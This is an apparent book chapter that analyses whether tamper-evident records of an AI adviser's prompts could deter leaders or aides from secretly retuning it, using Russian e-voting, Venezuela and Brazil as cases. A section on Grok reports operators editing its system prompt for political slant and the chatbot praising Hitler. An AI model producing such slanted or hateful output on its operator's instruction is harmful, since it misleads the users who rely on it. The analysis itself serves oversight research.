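Journalists in exile can publish what they find, but the ruler may still be able to punish their sources. Before Russia's 2026 parliamentary election, Meduza interviewed a veteran election researcher for *Russia’s elections weren’t always this dishonest* (2026) and withheld the researcher's name for security reasons. Almost all of Russia's independent media now work from abroad, and the authorities block their websites, as Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) explains. Even readers who get past the block cannot use statistical evidence to establish that officials falsified a result, because only a court can establish this and courts accept witness testimony but not statistical arguments, according to Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026).

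The public is in the weakest position to check a cabinet's adviser. Unlike voters, who know how they voted, citizens don't know what the adviser told the cabinet. If the government published the log heads, citizens could download them and confirm that nobody had rewritten the log, but they couldn't tell whether the advice in it was honest.

### Why a leader might want the record

Leaders who punish bad news tend to stop hearing it. In a version of this problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they really think. In 1958, when Mao Zedong was demanding record harvests, Chinese officials reported 375 million tonnes of grain, but the real harvest was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages based on the inflated reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions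 of people.

A recent Russian case is much less serious. In 2026 the authorities allowed Yabloko, a small liberal party that opposed the war in Ukraine, to register for the parliamentary election. Russian Election Monitor believes they had underestimated anti-war feeling. Interest in the party surged, and on 10 August the Supreme Court removed its list from the ballot. According to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026), the reports that reached President Vladimir Putin after the vote described the highest turnout since 2011 and almost no irregularities. Independent analysts thought more than half of the ruling party's votes were fabricated. Putin may know how officials produce such results, but a ruler who accepts welcome false figures will find it hard to get accurate ones when he needs them.

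An AI adviser could make this problem worse, because an aide who once had to persuade several experts to soften their advice can now edit one file. A tamper-evident record would let the leader detect the edit. Suppose the operator may load only configurations that the leader's private office has signed. Every morning, a program on the leader's own tablet compares the attested configuration with the last signed one. An aide who adds the line about the traffic forecast doesn't have the key to sign the new configuration, so the hashes differ and the leader finds out within a day.

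An autocrat could benefit from the record without a court, a free press or foreign help, and could order the agency to install it. This is the strongest argument for expecting an autocrat to adopt it. The leader would still depend on the technicians who built the check, but could have two teams that don't know each other inspect it.

The same design exposes tampering by aides, the agency, the supplier and intruders, but hides the leader's own retuning. If the leader wants the port approved, the private office can sign a configuration that includes the line. The hashes then match, the attestation passes, and the log shows an authorised update. If the private office also decides who receives log heads, it can keep them from ministers or have the operator show ministers a different log.

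A log that the leader can open also gives the leader more power over everyone else. If a minister asks the adviser what would happen if the leader retired, the leader can find out. Requiring a second signature from someone the leader can't dismiss, or sending every log head to all ministers automatically, would make the record a check on the leader too. Neither would weaken the check on aides, but a leader who wants only that check has no reason to agree.

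*The Democratic Illusion through the Technological Illusion* (2023) raises a similar concern about Active Citizen, a platform on which Moscow residents vote online about city matters. In 2017 City Hall announced a blockchain for the platform, saying it would make votes unalterable and let any internet user verify them. The study examines whether the blockchain did more to reinforce City Hall's power than to share it with residents. Moscow soon used a blockchain in elections too, where the outcome mattered far more.

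### Moscow's trial in 2019

On 8 September 2019, voters in three of Moscow's 45 districts could vote online for the city parliament. The city's Department of Information Technology ran the system, which stored each encrypted ballot on a private version of the Ethereum blockchain. *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Gaudry and Golovnev, 2019) explains that only approved computers, or nodes, could run this blockchain. The promise that nobody could remove a ballot therefore depended on enough of those nodes following the blockchain's rules.

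Outsiders got flaws corrected when the city wanted their help. The department had posted some of the code in July and offered up to 2 million roubles, about $30,000, to people who could break it. Gaudry recovered each of the system's three private keys in less than nine minutes on an ordinary computer. After the developers switched to longer keys, Golovnev found that the new version leaked one bit of information about each ballot, which could reveal the voter's choice in a two-way race. The developers fixed this too, but updated the public code only two days before the election.

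The city was less willing to let them check the count. The mayor's office had promised to provide a service for checking one's own vote, publish the decryption key, and give observers access to the whole blockchain. Meduza reported the day before the election that officials had dropped all three promises.

After the polls closed, officials reassembled the key from fragments held by seven of them and entered it in the blockchain anyway. *Technical difficulties* describes how Meduza's journalists copied the key, decrypted all 9,810 votes in the published file and found that they matched the official results exactly. In one district, the independent candidate Roman Yuneman had led by 581 votes among paper ballots but lost by 84 once officials added the online votes. Almost 1,400 votes had entered the blockchain within five minutes, which looked alarming, but the decrypted votes showed no suspicious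 advantage for any candidate, and technical faults seemed the likely cause.

A few hours later, the organisers cut off access to the blockchain. An official told the state news agency TASS that the department had published the key on purpose, but nobody explained why access was then cut off. Gaudry and Golovnev suspect it was a hurried response to press reports about threats to privacy. The threat was real, since Meduza's science editor had recorded his own online session and colleagues used the recording to find out how he had voted. An employer could have demanded such a recording from staff.

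Despite having every vote, the journalists couldn't tell how many ballots the system had issued. They could confirm that the department had counted the entries correctly, but not that a real voter had cast each one.

For the 2020 vote on constitutional amendments, the department changed the encryption again. Voters could decrypt their own ballots before the official count, according to Meduza's *Moscow’s online voting system has some major vulnerabilities* (2020). This made it easier to coerce them but also offered a partial check on the count.

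### The 2021 parliamentary election

About 2 million Muscovites, almost a third of the voter list, registered to vote online in the election of 17–19 September 2021. The Department of Information Technology again ran the system, using a new design that the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab had helped develop. Alexei Venediktov, the editor of the radio station Ekho Moskvy, led an official committee of observers. According to Russian Election Monitor, the same people controlled every node, so nobody independent could reject a change to the chain.

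Meduza's *Stop the steal, rock the vote* (2021) reports that online votes reversed the result in eight of Moscow's 15 districts. Light (2021), in The Moscow Times, describes opposition leads disappearing one by one until Kremlin-endorsed candidates had won all 15. Anastasia Bryukhanova, an independent, led by less than two percentage points in paper ballots but lost the online vote by 13. In the separate vote for party lists, the Communists narrowly led the ruling party, United Russia, in paper ballots, but United Russia's lead of roughly 450,000 online votes put it 14 points ahead overall.

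Observers could look at the blockchain on restricted computers at monitoring points, or use a website the department controlled. The two sometimes showed different figures, perhaps because of delays. At 20:00 on the last day, just as voting ended, the observers' node went offline. Officials first called this a technical fault. The technical director of Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital-rights group, said that the FSB, Russia's security service, had revoked the node's access key, and an opposition politician observing the vote said that access was still down at nine the next morning. More than 500 people, including members of local election commissions, signed an open letter calling on the city to annul the online results. Meduza's *Public monitors claim there’s no evidence of online voting irregularities in Moscow* (2021) quotes their complaint that nobody could verify what had happened in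 the 12 hours before the results came out.

Observers could also download an archive of the voting data. A programmer, Pyotr Zhizhin, analysed it and found 1,943,590 ballots issued but 2,021,969 received. Fraud could explain the difference, but so could "re-voting", which the city had introduced so that people whose employers made them vote in the office could vote again at home. Only their last ballot would count. Some 300,000 people re-voted, by Venediktov's figures. But the archive did not show which ballots replaced which, and more than a third of its encrypted ballots had not been decrypted. The department must therefore have used another system to calculate the result, and outsiders had no access to that system's code or data.

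Analysts could only look for statistical traces. Tatiana Mikhailova and other economists compared two explanations. If the authorities had got loyal state employees to vote online, United Russia's advantage should have been greatest in the eastern and southeastern districts, where the authorities were strongest, and the other parties' shares should have shrunk. If someone had transferred Communist votes to United Russia, the advantage should have been greatest in opposition areas, where the authorities' candidates needed more help, and the smaller parties' shares should have stayed about the same. The results looked more like a transfer, but Murmansk, Yaroslavl and Rostov showed a similar pattern even though they used a different online system without re-voting. Another statistician thought that real differences between online and paper voters might explain part of the pattern.

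Venediktov then published hourly graphs based on data that outsiders couldn't get. They showed that hundreds of votes for Bryukhanova from Saturday evening and Sunday morning had later gone to other candidates, and that opposition candidates in the other 14 districts had lost votes in the same way. Mikhailova said this looked more like someone with administrator access reassigning ballots than like voters changing their minds, although there were too few such votes to explain the overall result. Meduza concluded that there was no direct evidence of fraud and little chance of proving any.

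Officials denied all the accusations. The department said the results were late because it had repeated the count several times to make sure it included only each voter's last ballot. It also pointed out that opposition parties had urged their supporters not to vote online. Four days after the election, Venediktov announced that a technical recount had found no trace of hacking or ballot stuffing (The Moscow Times' *Online Vote Recount Shows No Sign of Election Fraud, Russian Officials Find*, 2021). The Communist Party refused to recognise the online results (The Moscow Times' *Russian Communist Party Says Won’t Recognize Moscow E-Voting Results*, 2021).

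The observers' committee also set up a technical audit group, which included Grigory Melkonyants, co-chair of the independent election monitor Golos. Russian Election Monitor's *First Findings of the Moscow's Remote Electronic Voting Technical Audit* (2021) summarises the group's interim report. The group concluded that most of the fraud claims it examined came from misunderstanding the system or overlooking other explanations. But it could not recount the votes independently, because it could not check from the available data how the system handled re-votes. It proposed a trial in which people would vote and re-vote openly, so that auditors could compare the system's total with the known result.

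### Online voting since 2021

A few days after the election, the national election commission promised that the next federal election would use a single online system that did not allow re-voting. In November 2026, Moscow and the federal platform still had separate procedures, according to Kommersant's *ДЭГ: как устроено онлайн-голосование и кому оно доступно* (2026).

Online voting has become normal in Moscow. Officials say 95% of the city's voters chose it in September 2024. In the parliamentary election of September 2026, Moscow issued 3,445,391 electronic ballots, according to Moskva 24's *Явка на электронное голосование в столице составила около 3,5 млн человек* (2026). Anyone can follow the voting through a public service, but specialists who want more advanced tools have to use them at the official observers' headquarters, according to the city news agency Moskva's *Общественный штаб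 организует наблюдение за электронным голосованием на выборах* (2026).

Melkonyants had the skill to question the system and, for a while, was officially invited to do so. Police arrested him in August 2023, and in May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in prison over alleged work with a banned foreign organisation. The charge did not concern the audit, but other experts will have noticed that one of its members was jailed.

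### One authority, one log

When one authority runs every node, only an outsider who kept an earlier copy can prove that the authority has rewritten the chain. In 2019 journalists saved the chain before access ended, so the department could not have changed a vote afterwards without them noticing. In 2021 outsiders could not reproduce the count from their archive, so the larger and more important election was harder to check than the trial.

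Even a perfect copy would not have shown who cast the ballots. The city decided which voters to register and which ballots to issue, and a log records a ballot from an invented voter the same way it records one from a real voter. The agency that runs a cabinet's AI adviser has the same control over what enters the adviser's log.

The final step, in which officials typed the online totals into the state's election database by hand, was outside the blockchain too. A cabinet has a similar gap if ministers read an aide's summary instead of the AI adviser's answer in the log. The log would then have to include the summary as well, and ministers would need a receipt for it.

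An honest authority would have had the same trouble proving its honesty. Perhaps loyal voters really did prefer to vote online and opposition supporters stayed away, but the department couldn't convince doubters of this without independent copies. A leader without such copies couldn't convince suspicious ministers that an adviser was run honestly, even if it was.

### Five custodians and one order

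Moscow's online voting also uses a split key. In September 2026 the official observers' headquarters chose five people to hold parts of the key that decrypts the votes, according to the Moskva agency's *В Москве утвердили хранителей ключа расшифрования электронного голосования* (2026). They were the head of the headquarters, the deputy chair of the city election commission, the speaker of the city parliament, the chair of the council of Moscow's municipalities and a member of the national election commission. Splitting the key makes it harder for any one of them to look at the votes early, but all five hold official posts in the same political system.

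The earlier figure for a three-of-five split, a 5.8% chance of losing an adviser's record for good, assumed that each custodian had a separate 20% chance of losing their share. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the leader will order all five to destroy their shares, and that they will obey. The chance of losing the record becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.058 ≈ 0.34, or 34%.

Adding custodians reduces only the second term, so the result can't fall below 30% as long as one order reaches them all. The same calculation applies if the leader orders them to open the record early.

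Custodians abroad would help as long as the leader's order doesn't reach them. For them, the table still uses the ordinary 20% chance of losing a share.

| Arrangement | Chance of loss without the order | Chance of loss with a 30% risk of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, all under one ruler | 5.8% | 34% |
| 5 of 9, all under one ruler | 2.0% | 31% |
| 51 of 101, all under one ruler | Almost zero | 30% |
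| 3 of 5, with three custodians abroad | 5.8% | 19% |
| 2 of 5, with three custodians abroad | 0.7% | 4% |

In the last arrangement, the leader can destroy the two shares at home, but any two of the three foreign custodians can still open the record. They could also open it without the government's permission. No security service would accept that for a record of a cabinet's questions, though one might accept it for a record of the configuration alone. The three foreign custodians should be in different countries so that another government can't coerce all of them with a single order.

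### What autocracies have tolerated

The simplest way to preserve some independent checking is to distribute copies before anyone knows which will matter. Each minister's device could automatically save the log heads and the receipts for the advice it displays. A leader who wanted to rewrite last month's log would then have to collect every device, which would make the ministers suspicious.

Russia still allows some checking of paper votes. After the 2026 election, a member of the commission at Moscow's polling station No. 2700 had to "fight" for a copy of the original tally sheet, according to Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026). The original gave United Russia 21.5%, and Shukshin used it as an example of results that officials later rewrote. *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (Shukshin, 2026) counts 73 changes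 in the published Moscow data, each moving votes from one party to another. Venezuela's opposition gathered such tally sheets from most of the country in 2024, but online votes don't produce local tally sheets.

Published figures also let people make their own copies. *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Nikolaeva and Khairutdinov, 2026) estimates from statistical anomalies that 18 million of United Russia's 30 million paper votes may have been false. But in 2021 the national commission's website began replacing the numbers with strange characters when anyone tried to copy them, though analysts could get round this by printing the page to a file. The Russian state tolerates some independent copies, but it obstructs the people who make them and ignores what they find.

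The witnesses could also be institutions abroad, such as a university or a court. They would receive only log heads, so the government would have little security reason to object. The leader could stop sending log heads at any time but couldn't take back those already sent.

Some autocracies have accepted outside checks in return for money or standing. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international scheme for oil, gas and mining, companies disclose what they paid a government, the government discloses what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two. In 2009, Azerbaijan, an autocracy, became the first country to meet the scheme's requirements. It left in March 2017, when the scheme's board suspended it for failing to ease restrictions on independent civic groups. North Korea accepted tamper-evident seals and cameras from the International Atomic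 Energy Agency at its Yongbyon nuclear site, but in December 2002 it broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors.

Both governments let outsiders check payments or nuclear material, which are much less sensitive for a ruler than private advice. The private drafts of Joseon Korea's historians are a closer precedent, though Joseon banned even those for a time.

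## Whether being found out stops a leader

North Korea broke the nuclear inspectors' seals knowing that the world would hear about it. A leader who retunes an AI adviser may care as little about being discovered. A good record can show ministers that somebody changed the adviser, but it gives the leader a reason to hold back only if discovery is likely to have unpleasant consequences.

### When retuning still pays

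A leader who weighs up the risks coldly will retune the adviser if

benefit > chance of detection × chance that others respond × cost of their response.

A leader who is found out could face a cabinet revolt, a string of resignations or a coup. Suppose the leader would gain 1 from getting the port approved and lose 10 in a cabinet revolt. Even if detection is certain, the leader gains on average by retuning the adviser unless a revolt is more than 10% likely. If ministers would notice the change only half the time, the chance that they revolt after noticing has to be above 20% to deter the leader.

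Because the leader can dismiss an aide, the aide faces different odds. The table keeps the benefit at 1 and the loss at 10, and the other inputs are guesses.

| Who retunes | Chance of detection | Chance of a response | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aide, without a record | 10% | 90% | 0.9 | Yes, just |
| An aide, with a record | 100% | 90% | 9 | No |
| The leader, without a record | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | Yes |
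| The leader, with a record | 100% | 5% | 0.5 | Yes |

The record makes retuning the AI adviser ten times as risky for both the leader and the aide, but it deters only the aide. Website certificates are an easier case because browser makers were likely to punish a dishonest issuer, since they could do so with little harm to themselves. A cabinet that tried to punish a leader would be confronting someone who can imprison its members.

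False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose ministers always accuse a leader who has retuned the adviser, and 15% of accusations lead to a revolt. The leader's expected loss from retuning is 1.5, which should outweigh the gain. But if ministers also mistake routine maintenance for retuning 40% of the time, an honest leader already faces an expected loss of 0.6. Retuning adds only 0.9, which is less than the leader gains from it. Leaders therefore have more reason not to retune the adviser if the verifier can tell a security fix from a political order.

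The leader can also make a revolt less likely by dismissing two outspoken ministers, and easier to survive by keeping a loyal palace guard.

### Ten ministers with the same alert

Whether ministers respond to a mismatch between the running system and the log depends partly on how they find out about it. Suppose ten ministers each get a private alert, and six must object to make the leader back down. A minister who objects gains 1 if at least five others also object, and loses 10 otherwise. Objecting is worthwhile only for a minister who is more than about 91% sure (10 ÷ 11) that at least five others will object. All ten may know about the mismatch and keep quiet because none of them knows who else got the alert.

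A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge. If the finance minister writes to the interior minister about the alert, the finance minister can't be sure that the message arrived. A reply settles that, but then the interior minister can't be sure that the reply arrived. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after two generals who must attack together but have only unreliable messengers, and have proved that no number of confirmations solves it. Showing the alert on a screen in the cabinet room while all ten ministers are looking at it avoids the problem.

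The same log can therefore have very different political effects depending on who sees its alerts and whether they see them together. A leader who has to accept a log would prefer one that alerts ministers individually, ideally at different times. Ministers who want protection should ask for alerts that they all see together.

Even then, the ministers have common knowledge only of a mismatch, which may have an innocent cause. The leader can blame a technical fault, as Moscow's officials did when the observers' node went offline during online voting. Ministers can make this excuse less plausible by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a violation, such as a changed prompt that nobody has explained within 24 hours. A public alert can also backfire, because if all ten ministers see it together and nobody speaks, they all learn that nobody is likely to speak next time either. A confident leader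 might retune the adviser openly for that reason.

### A court that can depose its ruler

The best argument that records can bind a leader is that the leader may gain from accepting them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, notes that leaders win power by promising rewards to their supporters but are tempted to break those promises once in office. Potential supporters can foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can punish has trouble recruiting them.

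In Myerson's model, leaders fight for control of an island. The winner collects the island's revenue until a challenger appears, and the side with more "captains" is more likely to win each battle. Under an absolute leader, each captain knows only their own dealings with the leader. With a "weak court", the captains meet and talk, so if the leader cheats one of them, they all find out and none will fight for the leader in the next battle. With a "strong court", they also depose the leader at once.

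Myerson gives an example with revenue of 90 a year (taking the model's unit of time as a year), a challenge about every five years and 30 captains on each side. Each captain needs a promise of 2.5 a year to be willing to fight, which leaves the leader 15. By the model's formulas, with future income discounted at 5% a year, keeping these promises is worth 100 to the leader. Cheating every captain and keeping all 90 a year until the next challenge is worth 360. A weak court can't prevent this, because the leader gains more by cheating even if he then loses the battle. The captains know this, so a leader with a weak court can't recruit anyone against a rival with 30 captains. Under a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so the leader can recruit.

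With the same numbers, a leader would still gain by cheating unless the captains deposed cheating leaders more than 72% of the time, since 28% of 360 is about 100.

Myerson's argument depends on shared knowledge. His captains act together because they meet at court, where they can infer from even one courtier's unexpected absence that something is wrong. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their courtiers and survived by making them too suspicious of one another to coordinate. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions, which can arise only if early supporters misjudge the leader they are helping into power.

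This theory may not protect a promise of honest advice. A captain knows at once that the money hasn't arrived, but a minister may never notice that a forecast was slanted, and some ministers may profit from the port. In Myerson's account, a court can also enforce other obligations if its members can observe a violation and would take it as a sign that the leader is no longer trustworthy. They are more likely to take it that way if the leader has regularly promised to respect the obligation.

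A leader could make such a promise about an AI adviser by announcing, on the day it enters service, that every minister will use the same configuration and see each change to it. The log would then let ministers observe a violation. They would probably care most about advice that affects who gets things they want. If a doctored forecast moves the port from one minister's region to a town where the leader's cousin owns the land, the other ministers may wonder whether they will be the next to lose out. Advice about people who have no allies among the ministers would have much less protection. Myerson notes that a leader may be able to cheat outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust.

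Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. A log head on a minister's phone provides no troops or money. In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers of the seven emirates have their own governments and revenues, so they might be better placed than most ministers to object if they received the log heads. Elsewhere, a record might still help people who already have some power over the leader to use that power together. But they seem unlikely to risk a confrontation over one line in a system prompt unless a great deal depended on it.

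### Grok's prompts

Elon Musk's company xAI has repeatedly retuned its chatbot Grok in public view. In February 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that an update to the system prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users could find the instruction because xAI didn't hide its prompts. In a statement Willison quotes, the company said it left them visible so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do.

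Some edits were easy to defend. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI patched Grok the same month after the chatbot told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. In May, however, an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok began raising the subject unprompted. xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub (Techyes, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*).

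Publication did not stop the political edits. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes what followed. By 6 July the prompt included an instruction to give politically incorrect answers. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. On 11 July xAI instructed Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly. Four days later it brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

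Outsiders noticed these changes quickly. On 8 July, Fortune reported that users were accusing Musk of tilting Grok to the right again. When xAI changed the prompt to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions, it announced the edit itself and shared the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025).

However, xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts quoted an instruction that did not appear in any prompt it had published. Willison attributed this gap in the published history to a manual publishing process and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. The omission may have been an oversight, but readers of the repository couldn't have seen the most important edit that month.

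The New York Times tested the edits by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Musk could therefore change Grok's politics quickly but not precisely. A business version that lacked the added instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant.

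Outsiders might have detected the edits even if xAI had published nothing. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same few general questions before and after a possible change of prompt. They converted the answers into lists of numbers and tested whether the average before differed from the average after by more than chance would explain. With a real Grok 4 prompt, the test flagged all 37 altered versions and none of the 13 unaltered pairs. Detection was therefore close to certain, at least for a public chatbot.

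The responses were mild by comparison. The apology and the withdrawn instruction in July followed Grok's praise for Hitler, not its steady drift to the right. Within about a week of those posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Exposure also can't embarrass an owner who is proud of the edits, and Musk made no secret of wanting different answers. New England Public Media (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

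Grok's behaviour kept changing in 2026, and Timoneda found a large change between two releases. When Grok took a position on abortion, its average answer to strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 in February to between 3.9 and 4.7 in July, on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 10 (most permissive). Strongly conservative users still got answers close to 0. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change. If it came from training, the published prompts would not reveal it.

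xAI's prompt repository was still public about a year after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, but it covers a shrinking part of what the company sells. Grok Bot, another xAI product, will use other companies' models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as Musk announced in October 2026 (Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Grok's history of political edits did not stop the US government from using it for America.gov.

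Nobody knows what xAI would have done if its prompts had been secret, and it may have avoided some edits because people would see them. But a chatbot's users can quickly switch to a competitor, whereas ministers can't choose another adviser without the leader's consent. A leader should therefore have even less to fear from exposure than Musk did.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela, records distributed in advance exposed a false result almost completely. Voters in the presidential election of 28 July 2024 used about 30,000 electronic voting machines. When voting closed, each machine printed a tally sheet before sending its results to the national electoral council. The sheet carried a machine-readable code and other security features. Poll workers and the parties' witnesses signed it, and the witnesses were entitled to copies.

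The council announced that night that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51% of the vote. It later raised this to 52%, against 43% for the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and did not publish results for individual machines. The opposition had trained volunteers across the country to collect the printed sheets, and it put scans from about 83% of the machines online. These showed González with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with about 30%.

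The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. González led by about 4 million votes in the published sheets, and the missing machines would have recorded only about 2 million votes if they averaged as many as the others. The Associated Press counted the scans itself and also found a large majority for González. A panel of United Nations experts examined a sample of the published sheets and found that they had the security features of the originals.

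Maduro stayed in power, and the authorities arrested some 2,000 street protesters. Venezuela's supreme court upheld the official result in August, González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. A year later, American forces captured him and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, so even after Maduro's removal, the winner shown by the tally sheets did not take office.

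In the model's terms, detection was certain and the evidence was common knowledge, since anyone could look up their own polling station. Many people responded, but the army stood by Maduro, so he could withstand their response, and the benefit of cheating was the presidency. A leader would gain far less from a slanted port assessment and might give it up more easily. But a few ministers with a failed proof would lack the strength of numbers that Venezuela's voters had.

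The design of the tally sheets is still well worth copying. Each voting machine printed its tally before anyone could adjust the national total, and thousands of people carried copies home. Scans of the sheets gave foreign governments firm grounds for refusing to recognise Maduro's victory. Receipts saved on ministers' own devices would provide the same kind of evidence about an AI adviser.

### Brazil's audit lottery

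Brazilian mayors had more to fear from discovery. In 2003 the federal government created an audit office, which began choosing municipalities by public lottery and checking how they spent federal money. For each audit, 10 to 15 inspectors spend a week or two examining accounts and visiting building sites. The office publishes their report and sends it to prosecutors, the police, the courts and the municipal council. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

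*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares what inspectors found in municipalities that had been audited before with what they found in those audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit. Because the lottery chose which places to audit, the difference should be the effect of that earlier audit. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of their neighbours. In municipalities with local media, corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality audited.

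An earlier audit also made legal action, such as a police crackdown or a federal conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors' decisions to separate the effects of fear of prosecution, fear of losing an election, and changes in who ran for office. Fear of legal and similar penalties explained 72% of the fall in corruption. In their simulations, raising those penalties by 10% would cut corruption by about 9.8%. Making audits 10% more likely would cut it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among those in their second and last consecutive term. These percentages depend on the model, but they fit the idea that detection and punishment each increase the other's effect.

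Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that high-level bureaucrats stayed in office after these audits even when inspectors had found strong evidence of corruption. Avis and colleagues found no improvement in ordinary mismanagement.

A Brazilian mayor can't dismiss the federal police, so the audits are limited evidence of how a head of state would behave. They are much more relevant to the people below the leader. If every ministry had its own AI adviser, a central inspectorate could pick a few at random each month, compare their configurations with the log and re-run some of their answers. Officials who expected a penalty would probably tamper less, though an 8% improvement would leave most of the tampering in place. To check the leader's own adviser in the same way, the inspectors would need prosecutors whom the leader hadn't appointed.

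### Vietnam's delegates online

Members of Vietnam's National Assembly can question ministers in special sessions, parts of which are televised. Before 2010, however, finding out what a particular delegate had said meant searching transcripts of 200 pages or more. For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran randomly selected 144 of 462 delegates and worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to give each one a web page. The page had transcripts of the delegate's speeches and questions, and a scorecard comparing the delegate with others.

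On average, delegates with web pages behaved no differently from the rest, but they became more cautious where more people had internet access. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per 100 people, delegates with pages asked about one question fewer than they probably would have otherwise. The share of their questions that criticised the government fell by about 12 percentage points relative to the other delegates. They also made more speeches in debates on draft laws, where no minister has to answer.

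They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats in the 2011 election. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters were responsible. Officials renominated fewer of these delegates, and those who had kept asking questions tended to run in districts that were harder to win. Delegates without pages got slightly easier districts if they had asked questions. The party apparently tolerated criticism as long as few people noticed it.

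The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers randomized the web pages but could not randomize internet access, so other features of the big cities may explain part of the pattern. The drop in renominations was significant only at the 10% level, and Malesky and colleagues say their findings on punishment should not be treated as conclusive. *Sunshine works*, Anderson's comment for the World Bank, disputes their reading of the experiment. *Safety in Numbers* (Phan, 2025) agrees with Malesky and colleagues that transparency can backfire in a regime like Vietnam's, but for a different reason: it may change what officials believe about the risks of corruption.

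The delegates with web pages were the people asking the awkward questions, so exposure made it easier for their superiors to punish them. A cabinet adviser's log could expose ministers in the same way. Ministers will probably stop asking the adviser whether the leader's port would lose money if their colleagues can see who asked. This is another reason to keep individual questions sealed, even if everyone can see changes to the prompt immediately.

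### Denial, refusal and later trials

Supporters of tamper-evident records can accept all this and still argue that being found out is a nuisance to a leader even if nobody revolts. A leader facing a mismatch has to invent an explanation, and other people have to repeat it. If this has a cost of its own, retuning pays only if

benefit > chance of detection × (cost of denial + chance of a response × cost of the response).

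With a 5% chance of a revolt and certain detection, the second part of the sum is 0.5. If denial adds a loss of 0.6, the total is 1.1, and a leader who would gain 1 from the port should leave the adviser alone. Embarrassment may therefore be enough to deter a leader when the favour is small. Maduro's government accepted much more harm from denial because it had much more to lose. Denial may do almost no harm to a leader who controls the press, and a leader who boasts about the change doesn't need to deny it.

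The record may also help officials who don't want to carry out an order. An engineer told to add the line about the traffic forecast can reply that every minister will see the edit within minutes. This is safer than calling the order wrong, since the engineer appears to be protecting the leader. Some leaders would then drop the idea. Nobody outside the room would know, so these successes would be almost impossible to count.

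A record that names only the engineer could make things worse. xAI blamed individual employees in both February and May 2025, and a log entry showing who typed the change would make such an explanation more convincing. The log therefore also needs the signature of whoever gave the order. The Vietnamese results suggest that a written list of officials who refused would endanger them, so any refusal should be recorded in the sealed part.

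Records can also outlast a ruler's power. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 until rebels overthrew him in 1990. In 2001, Human Rights Watch researchers found thousands of documents in the former headquarters of his political police. The documents named 1,208 people who had died in detention. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison. The files helped prove a chain of command that he could otherwise have denied.

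They did nothing for his victims at the time, and a trial 26 years later is a weak deterrent. If a leader discounts the future at 5% a year, a penalty of 10 after 26 years is equivalent to only about 2.8 today. If the chance of receiving it is one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.28, too little to outweigh the port. Slanting advice is also rarely a crime in itself. Prosecutors would more often use the log to show what a leader knew, for example that the adviser had warned of deaths before somebody edited out the warning. The prospect of a trial may also give a guilty leader another reason to cling to power or destroy the record.

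A successor has more immediate uses for the record. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev read documents about Stalin's purges to a party congress, which discredited Stalin and helped Khrushchev against rivals who had been closer to Stalin. A new leader who inherits an AI adviser also needs to know which past decisions relied on doctored assessments. But the leader also inherits the power to retune the adviser, and may keep that power even after exposing the old edits.

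### False assurance

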